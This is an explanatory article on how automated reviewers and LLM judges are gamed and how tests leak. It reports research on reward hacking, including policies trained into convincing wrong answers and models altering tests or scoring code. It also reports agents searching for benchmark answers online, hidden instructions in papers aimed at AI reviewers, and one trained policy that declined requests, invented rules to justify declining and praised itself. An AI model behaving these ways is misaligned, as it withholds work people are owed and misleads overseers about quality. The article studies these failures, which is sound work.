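# How automated reviewers are gamed and how tests leak from one session to the next

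## Automated reviewers, proxies and leaks

An automated reviewer is a program or AI system that scores, accepts or rejects work without a person deciding each case. Unit tests, which are short programs that check other programs, are an old kind. The newer kind is a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, which reads an answer, a scientific paper or code and returns a grade or a critique. Organisations use these reviewers because they are fast and cheap, and because AI systems now produce more work than people have time to read.

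The verdicts of automated reviewers can lose meaning in two ways. Those under review may learn to produce what the reviewer accepts, which is not always good work. The test's questions, answers and marking habits may also spread with repeated use, until a high score reflects knowledge of the test more than ability.

### Where automated reviewers work

Much automated reviewing happens while developers train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reviewer gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The reward may come from ordinary tests or from a language model's opinion. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a growing family of methods that train on AI feedback, including some in which a model grades its own answers. Benchmarks, the standard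 tests for comparing finished models, use similar automated grading. The US standards agency NIST describes AI evaluations as benchmark tasks combined with automatic grading functions, which let evaluators assess models at scale.

Scientific publishing has moved more cautiously. AAAI, a large AI research conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers produced one AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper. These reviews carried no score and replaced no human reviewer, so the system only advised the people making the decisions. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

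In other cases, human and automated review are harder to separate. ICML 2026, another large conference, forbade some of its reviewers to use language models at all, and Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of the survey respondents under that ban had used one anyway. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better on every criterion they measured. Another language model, from a different developer, did most of the comparing, and former journal editors judged a sample.

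Automated review has gone furthest in software, where reviewers check pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its Copilot reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on its platform, and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. Anthropic's Claude Ship can go beyond commenting and approve routine changes itself where a team's written policy allows, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Often a model from the same company as the reviewer also wrote the code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those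 agents wrote.

None of this has to lower quality. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later reverted fell by over 40%. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without raising reverts or incidents. Reverts are sensible to track, but they include only the bad changes that somebody noticed, so the revert rate is another proxy for the quality the team cares about.

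### Judges and scorers

A scorer is an automated reviewer made of ordinary code, such as a set of unit tests or a check that an answer exactly matches a stored one. A judge is a language model used as an automated reviewer. Scorers are consistent but narrow. A program can pass a unit test and do nothing else right. Judges can assess things no simple rule captures, such as whether a proof is clear or a criticism is fair, but researchers have documented their biases towards longer answers and more agreeable ones.

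A judge's reliability also depends heavily on whether it has a correct answer to compare the work with. If it has the solution to a mathematics problem, it only has to decide whether the submitted work reaches the same result. A reference-free judge, which has no such solution, must work out the mathematics itself, and much of its evidence comes from the submission, whose author is trying to pass. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats such a judge as a measure that can itself go wrong, by drifting towards rewarding fluency when no ground truth constrains it.

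ReviewBench, GitHub's benchmark for AI code reviewers, combines both ways of grading. It gives each reviewer the same 219 pull requests. One group of metrics compares the reviewer's findings with a "golden set" of problems that GitHub validated beforehand. Because a good reviewer may find a real bug that isn't in the set, a second group uses an AI judge to decide whether the extra findings are valid. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub compares systems mainly by the share of known problems they find, and uses the judge-assisted figures to examine each system individually. That seems reasonable, because although the fixed list misses some real bugs, a reviewer cannot add to it by explaining a finding persuasively.

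### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than AI. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The later, better-known wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In that wording, the target is the measure itself. Below, "target" means the quality that a reviewer's score stands for, and "proxy" means the score.

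Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Because no proxy is exact, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the proxy's error. A team that keeps the highest-scoring of a hundred AI-written summaries will tend to keep one that the judge overrated.

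In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy was reliable. The proxy may have approximated the goal only within the ordinary range, or its relationship to the goal may change past some point, as when a wind gauge under-reads in winds stronger than it was designed for. A judge that grades ordinary essays accurately may give top marks to the odd, overloaded prose produced by thousands of rounds of optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes abruptly as optimisation gets stronger.

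Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a proxy breaks its link to the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may come to reward length, and a developer who pads every answer then raises the score without making the answers more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses length as its example. Picking the longest of several honest drafts may still favour the informative ones, but lengthening a draft once it is written breaks the link between length and informativeness.

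Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. An author who knows that a language model screens submissions can write the paper for the model and disregard human readers. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as unlikely to be capable of adversarial strategies and includes a caution that its formulas might fail for models that are. By 2025, evaluators cited by NIST had seen models alter the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score.

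*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional category is not what Goodhart was talking about. Both points have some merit. An adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, and Goodhart was describing a policy that changes behaviour, whereas regressional error needs no change of behaviour. But that is a good reason to keep the regressional category for automated review, since it describes what happens to a score when everyone is honest.

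### A worked example of selection

Suppose an operator (the person or organisation that builds, submits or runs the system under review) asks a model for 100 drafts of the same report. A judge scores each draft, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. The drafts' true quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. Each score equals the draft's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so the judge is noisy but unbiased.

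Scores then vary more than quality does, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft should score about 50 + 2.51 × 14.1 ≈ 85. How good is it? The general rule is

expected quality = average + (variance of quality ÷ variance of score) × (score − average).

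Here the ratio is 100 ÷ 200, one half. The winner's expected quality is about 68.

| Drafts scored | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if the judge has a rare blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 61 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 58 |

Selection did help, since the chosen draft is worth 68 and a random one is worth 50. The operator has no better option than to keep the highest-scoring draft. The error is reporting its score of 85 as its worth. This error also grows as the operator generates more drafts, because each extra batch is another chance for the reviewer to score one too high.

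With a more accurate judge, the winning draft can be better even though its score is lower. If the standard deviation of the judge's error falls from 10 to 5, the highest score among 100 drafts drops to about 78, but the expected quality of the winning draft rises to 72.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because an operator who knows how noisy the judge is can correct the estimate from 85 to 68 but still ends up with the same draft.

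The last column of the table drops the assumption of well-behaved noise. One draft in 1,000 now happens to contain something that makes the judge score it above all others, whatever its quality. With ten drafts this hardly matters. With 1,000 there is a 63% chance of at least one such draft, and the expected quality of the winner falls below what 100 drafts gave. With 10,000 it is back at about 50, no better than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that normally distributed error produces only a weak Goodhart effect. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large differences in quality, the top scores become negatively correlated with quality, and selecting harder makes the result worse. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under heavy selection, where its rarest and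 largest mistakes decide the outcome.

### Sessions, exposure and leakage

So far the reviewer's weaknesses have turned up by chance. They turn up much sooner when somebody knows where to look.

A session is one run of a test or audit, from the moment the system receives the task to the moment the score comes back. Exposure is how often systems have met a given item, or how much of a test past sessions have revealed. For example, if the first session shows 20 questions from a bank of 200, the bank's exposure is a tenth. Leakage is the passing of information about the test to the party under test. Exposure and leakage usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. If nothing from a session survives, including the record and the score, its items have been exposed but no information has leaked. If somebody posts all the answers online before the first session, the test has leaked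 before any of its items have been exposed.

Test questions and their answers are the most obvious things to leak. They may appear in a model's training data, or an agent with web access may find them during the test. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models searching for benchmark answers online, and that their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks. The damage is at least confined to the leaked questions, so replacing them restores the test.

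New questions do not help when the grading rule has leaked, because knowledge of what a reviewer rewards carries over to every item it grades. King and Worthington guarded against this in their comparison of human and AI reviews. They wrote the AI reviewer's specially tuned instructions before any judging, kept the judge's rubric out of them and never adjusted them in response to the judge's scores. Some disclosure of the rule is normal, because authors and students need to know what counts as good work. The trouble comes from the part of the rule that nobody intended, such as giving longer work higher scores.

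A benchmark's item distribution can also leak, even if every item and rubric stays secret. A developer may learn that a benchmark consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in English, train for those, and neglect other languages and open-ended work. Truong, Wang and colleagues stress in *Strategic Evaluation* that this narrowing persists even when no items leak. The resulting score may be accurate for the kind of question on the test, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of general ability. Fresh questions from the same source will only confirm the score. Truong and colleagues propose correcting the distribution continually, as users report failures that the benchmark did not predict.

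Gaming and leakage reinforce each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) restates Goodhart's law for AI judges: under enough pressure, a system tends to satisfy the reward signal instead of the true objective when the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy. Leakage makes the signal easier still to satisfy. An operator who knows nothing about a judge has to generate drafts by trial and error, as in the example above, and may need thousands to hit a blind spot that a leak would let them exploit with one.

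Optimisation causes leakage because each score gives information about the reviewer as well as the work. Anyone who revises and resubmits therefore learns about the reviewer, even unintentionally. Truong and colleagues model the resulting loss as growing with the number of tasks revealed per round multiplied by the number of rounds.

An evaluator can slow the process by revealing less, but a score based on fewer tasks is noisier, and noise turned a draft worth 68 into a winner with 85. ReviewBench has a milder version of this problem. It publishes a system's score on first entry and afterwards only when the system beats its own previous score. This limits what the public leaderboard reveals, but it also makes each later score the best of several tries.

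## What happens when a model is trained or selected against a judge

In the worked example of selection, the operator chose one draft out of a hundred and did not change the model that wrote them. Training against a judge repeats that choice thousands of times, and each round changes the model so that it writes more answers like the chosen ones. If one draft in a thousand exploits a flaw in the judge by luck, training can lead the model to exploit that flaw in most of what it writes.

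### The loop

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". It answers each question several times, and the judge's scores serve as the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, and raises the probability of the one the judge accepted relative to the one it rejected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a group of answers, often eight, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The change is larger for rewards further from the group's average.

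Correctness affects training only through the judge's verdict, so if the judge accepts both a wrong answer and a correct one, training reinforces them equally. If the policy struggles to get more questions right but can easily make wrong answers look right, training will mostly produce convincing wrong answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, describes a school problem about how many pictures three children drew altogether. The policy correctly worked out the three numbers as 5, 8 and 28 and set out each step in order, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) scored the answer at 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. The answer was neatly presented and contained an ordinary mistake rather than a trick.

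### How the pass rate comes apart from accuracy

Let EM, for "exact match", be the policy's true accuracy. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so the judge's overall pass rate is

p = EM × TPR + (1 − EM) × FPR.

Subtracting EM from both sides gives the judge–truth gap, the share of work the judge accepts minus the share that is correct:

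p − EM = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × (1 − TPR).

The first term is the wrong work that the judge accepts, and the second is the correct work that it rejects. The two offset each other, so the gap can be zero even when the judge makes many mistakes in both directions. When the judge accepts everything, FPR is 1, the second term is zero, and the gap reaches its maximum of 1 − EM.

In one run in Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the policy began with an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge accepted 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones. The judge therefore accepted about 72% of all answers (0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716). After training, it accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers, while the policy's accuracy and the share of correct answers the judge accepted had hardly changed. The overall acceptance rate rose to about 92%, and the increase came from wrong answers.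 The share of accepted answers that were correct fell from about 28% to about 22%.

The 1 − EM limit follows from the fact that a pass rate cannot exceed 1, so no experimental result could contradict it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can measure how close the gap comes to the limit, which varies a great deal.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

Zhou used self-play, in which a model judges its own answers. In each round the model answered 128 grade-school maths questions four times each, judged the answers without a reference solution, and trained with DPO on the accepted and rejected ones. Zhou switched off the model's usual step-by-step reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy low.

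Zhou checked the effect of the training against a hidden anchor, a correctness check that is hidden from the judge and never used in training. In this case, the check was an exact match between the policy's final number and the one in the dataset's solutions. The audit covered 1,319 test questions and three seeds, which are repeat runs from different random starting points. After two rounds, the average pass rate had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy had gone from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.735, close to the 0.791 maximum possible at the starting accuracy. In longer runs of five rounds, on a smaller sample, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat.

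Since the policy and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou therefore had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had changed. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, which is not what the known biases of judges would suggest.

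A control run tested whether DPO inflates a judge's verdicts regardless of what it trains on. The run used exact match as the reward and kept everything else the same. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 0.03, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

The errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table shows how several judges marked the policy's answers in one run, before and after self-play. Discrimination is TPR minus FPR, so a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate scores zero.

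| Judge | False-positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B (same family, larger) | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B (different family) | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (different family) | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 |

Gemma was fooled about as badly as the policy's own judge. The case of Llama is less clear, because its false-positive rate rose by only nine points and more than half of its lost discrimination came from rejecting more correct answers. Still, the overlap between families developed during training. Afterward, judges from all three families newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and for 117 of them, none of the three had accepted the policy's earlier answer to the same question. Shared errors like these limit how much a panel of judges can help.

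The gap was small where accuracy was high. When Zhou let the same policy reason step by step, the policy's accuracy began at 0.836, so the gap could be at most 0.164. Self-play produced a gap of 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the policy was 89% accurate, the gap was slightly negative. These results are weak evidence that the judge was reliable. In the step-by-step setting, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play, and the gap stayed small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

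Zhou says the model's reasoning was switched off to set its accuracy while keeping the task fixed. A sceptic could object that nobody trains a model this way, but Zhou argues that any model working near the edge of its ability will also have low accuracy. There is some support for this in programming, where a small policy that could reason freely solved about 30% of recent problems and already had a gap of 0.275 before any training.

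It is less certain how reliably self-play leads to exploitation. When Zhou repeated the loop with a Gemma policy, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five seeds and did not rise in the other two. A single run without inflation therefore doesn't show that the judge is safe to train against.

### Rise and fall, or no rise at all

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, was the first study to measure this kind of failure carefully, and it found a different pattern. It examined reward models, which are language models trained to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against the smaller models.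 As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

They described the curves with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. The gold score is then

- d(α − βd) under best-of-n, which is the selection of the worked example with n drafts;
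- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peaks.

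Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of data used to train the proxy, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL divergence the operator allows. Allowing much more divergence than the data can support brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, because it only doubles log M.

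In Wang's experiments, accuracy hardly rose at all. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of school maths. The eight judges were unmodified models that judged only whether the final answer was correct, without a reference answer. Wang trained 12 policy–judge pairs with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose more than 0.04 above its starting point in any pair. The table gives some of the results, with two control runs that rewarded correct answers directly.

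| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at step 150 | Acceptance, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
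| Correct answers | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.32 | – |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.65 | – |

In the top row, the judge accepts everything and the policy gets almost nothing right, which is close to the worst possible result. The row also shows a weakness in how Zhou applies the limit on the gap. Zhou calculates the ceiling from the policy's accuracy before training, on the grounds that self-play doesn't change accuracy. That ceiling would be 0.67 for this policy, but its accuracy collapsed and the gap reached 0.98. An operator who wants a worst-case figure therefore can't safely assume that accuracy won't change.

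Control runs that rewarded correct answers help show how much of this was due to the judges. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 in these runs, so it could improve with a true reward but did not with the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Its failure to improve may therefore have had nothing to do with the judges, although the weakest judge surely contributed to its collapse.

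Somebody watching only the training logs could have missed all this, because accuracy on the training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 0.51 to 0.74. During training, a policy samples its answers with some randomness. When Wang checked four of these pairs, most of the rise came from the samples clustering around the answer the policy would have given without that randomness. That answer was hardly more often correct than before.

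*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small calculation to suggest a reason why quality rises first in some experiments and not in others. It applies best-of-n to a model with five possible outputs, whose true quality ranges from 0 to 0.9. If the judge overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces, average quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at about eight draws and then falls towards 0.10, as with the rare blind spot in the worked example. If the judge instead overrates a bad output that the model already produces half the time, quality falls from the first extra draw.

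Before training began, Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and Wang's weaker judges accepted about half, so the policies had to change little to find errors they could exploit. That would explain the missing rise, though neither experiment tested this directly.

The older pattern, in which accuracy rises and then falls, still occurs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths against a smaller judge. Accuracy peaked at about 0.73 and then declined while the reward kept rising. An operator can keep the gain by stopping at the peak, but as Kenton and colleagues point out, finding the peak requires correct answers, and an operator who had those would not need the judge. If accuracy never rises, stopping early only limits the damage.

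### The judge's skill or the capability gap

Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. This is plausible because a judge catches only the errors it can recognise, and a more capable policy can make errors it can't. When they weakened their judge further, by switching off its reasoning and restricting it to short replies, the policy exploited it sooner. But weakening the judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap between it and the policy, so the result is equally consistent with the view that only the judge's own skill matters.

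If only the judge's skill matters, an operator can measure it once and keep using the judge as policies improve. If the gap between the judge's skill and the policy's matters, the operator needs a stronger judge for each stronger policy.

Wang tried to separate the two accounts. He measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He measured exploitation by how far the false-positive rate had moved from its starting value towards 1. With the 7B judge and the smaller policy, for example, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, which is 37% of the way. Across the 12 pairs, exploitation fell as AUC rose (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less. Size alone did not determine exploitation across families, since the false-positive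 rates of judges with seven or eight billion parameters moved 37%, 67% and 85% of the way to 1.

The most direct evidence against the gap account comes from two comparisons that Wang specified in advance. In one, the 0.5B policy faced a 3B judge and the 1.5B policy faced a 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy, so on the gap account it should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge to get halfway to accepting everything. It got there 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison also went against the gap account.

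Even so, 12 pairs are too few to settle the question, and each had only two to four runs. Wang computes the gap by subtracting a figure for the policy's accuracy from the judge's skill on a log-odds scale. With only two policies, that figure takes only two values, so ranking the pairs by gap or by skill gives similar orders. When Wang compared how well the gap and skill predicted the speed and depth of exploitation, the interval for the difference reached zero in both cases.

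The design also lacks a judge clearly weaker than its policy, which is the case that matters most to the gap account. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The clearest evidence on much weaker judges comes from an older study, in which Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of only 12 million. The larger policy exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. That counts against the gap account, but the study compared only two policy sizes, and a trained reward model may fail differently from a judge that works from instructions. For now, the judge's skill is the better-supported predictor of how deep exploitation goes. A decisive test would need many policies of different strengths, some of them clearly stronger than the judge.

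### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not predict which of its flaws a model will learn to exploit in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that have the reference answer but still accept certain empty or meaningless responses. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and another 93.3%, but on hard questions policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run.

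A flawed response can spread during training only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied these two rates for each response before training began. The response with the highest product was the first to spread in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's false-positive rate alone, which is what an audit of the judge without the policy would measure, predicted the first response to spread in only six of those runs. The rate at which the policy produced each response predicted it in two.

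Lyu and colleagues had to train the policy on examples of these habits before the runs. Without that training, the base policy gave such responses only 19 times in about 175,000, and it never exploited the judge in the control runs. Their method predicts which of a policy's existing habits will spread, but it is less informative about new ones.

Exploitation occurred only on hard questions because GRPO reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when the judge accepts few others in its group. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. A fake answer to an easy question gains little because the judge also accepts several real ones, but on a hard question it may be the only answer accepted. Low accuracy also increases the risk by leaving more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

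### Selection and prompts, with no change to the model

This can happen without any training. In Zhou's programming experiment, a small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 problems, then judged them and picked one. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's approval and the test results grew from 0.20 to 0.59. An operator relying on the judge would have seen a steep improvement when the programs had barely improved.

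Best-of-n also shows why distance from the original model is a poor guide to risk. Its KL divergence from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates. The 0.5B policy in Wang's study had a KL divergence of 5 to 7 before its 3B judge was 30% of the way to accepting everything. Wahi proves that limiting the distance limits how much the gap can grow, provided the judge's errors have a maximum size. But a policy closer to the original can still exploit the judge more, if its small move is towards the judge's error.

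Other results for selection are more encouraging. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges picked the best of several responses to open-ended questions, and the average gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 points with 40. A separate model graded the responses, which is weaker evidence than unit tests because one of the two judges belonged to the grader's own family and judges often miss the same errors. These results are compatible with Zhou's, since selection works when there are good candidates and the judge can tell them from bad ones. According to Wahi, the analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for several patterns as n grows, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

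An operator can also change a model's instructions instead of the model itself. In automated prompt optimisation, a second model proposes changes to the prompt, and the operator's system keeps those that score better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's field report on such systems in contract and compliance review, describes an optimiser that exploited a judge's bias towards certain terms by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation opened with them. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

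In another case from the same report, a data error had marked a contract as compliant when it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the faulty label and counted this as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt. In a single test, the bad label would have lowered the score by one mark, but because the optimiser acted on the judge's verdict, the system lost an ability it had. Wahi's test suites were small, between 9 and 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs, so these results are better read as examples of what can happen than as estimates of how often it does.

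People can read prompts, unlike trained weights, so a reviewer can spot the borrowed vocabulary and restore the old version. Until someone does, the exploit applies to every case the system handles.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Most of the judges so far gave a quick verdict, and a natural improvement is to let the judge reason at length first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, such as essays, that have no single correct answer. They took the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate them, some with reasoning and some without. These judges then supplied the reward for training other models.

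The judges that did not use reasoning, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all failed. The policies reached nearly the maximum score from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop but did not prevent it.

When a model was trained against a reasoning judge of only four billion parameters, its gold-standard score kept rising until the end of training. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted this, because the 4B reasoning judge had agreed with the gold standard slightly less often on a fixed set of answers than the 14B judge without reasoning. The 4B judge had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the written reasoning also failed.

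Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of their best-scoring policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B. In all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected, the policy declined the request, invented a rule that made declining look correct, and added text praising its own response. They had already put warnings against manipulation in the judges' instructions, and adding warnings about this pattern did not stop the gold-standard judge from rewarding it.

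The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different questions, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses. In creative writing it beat the benchmark's baseline model about 90% of the time, which placed it above several much larger commercial models. Policies that started from two other models did not reach that level, so reasoning judges do not always lead to this outcome. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both made by OpenAI and may share weaknesses that other judges lack.

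The gold standard here was another judge, whereas Zhou's hidden anchor was a comparison with a known number, which persuasive text cannot change and which an essay does not have. The training judge, the gold-standard judge and the public benchmark all indicated success, and the researchers discovered the failure only by reading what the model had written.

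## Authors and developers who revise until an AI reviewer approves

People can optimise against an AI reviewer without training a model. An author can submit a draft, revise it in response to the criticisms, and repeat until the score is high enough. The author can make the edits or have a language model make them.

### Why authors can now run the loop

Authors have always revised in response to reviews, but human panels are slow and unpredictable. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers and one rejected about half of those the other accepted. In the study's own sample of conference papers, the scores that different human reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.31. An author who adapts a paper to one panel therefore learns little about what the next will want.

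AI reviewers are quicker and cheaper to consult than human reviewers. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where a complete AI review takes about ten hours on average and resubmitted versions generally score higher. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers in response to AI reviews for about $0.25 per paper.

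AI reviewers can be consistent enough for an author to tell whether an edit helped. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same model scored the same paper repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 on a ten-point scale. Other AI reviewers are less consistent. When Hatzel and colleagues ran each review three times, at least one score differed for 37% of papers.

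Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid and punish with rejection. Baumann and colleagues say that rewriting the visible text to get a better AI review breaks no current conference policy.

### What rewriting does to the score

Baumann and colleagues took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. They gave a language model each paper's full text and an AI review of it, told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score, and had an AI reviewer score the result. They tried all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average, a single rewrite raised the score by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10.

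They call this "paper laundering" and describe the changes as mostly stylistic. Part of their evidence is that the new versions contained more emphatic words, such as "robust", and more hedges, such as "may". But a hedge can improve a paper by correcting an overstated claim. The rewrites involved no new experiments, but one of the prompts also asked the model to add missing content and analyse the existing results more deeply. They acknowledge that some edits were substantive, though they say these were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support.

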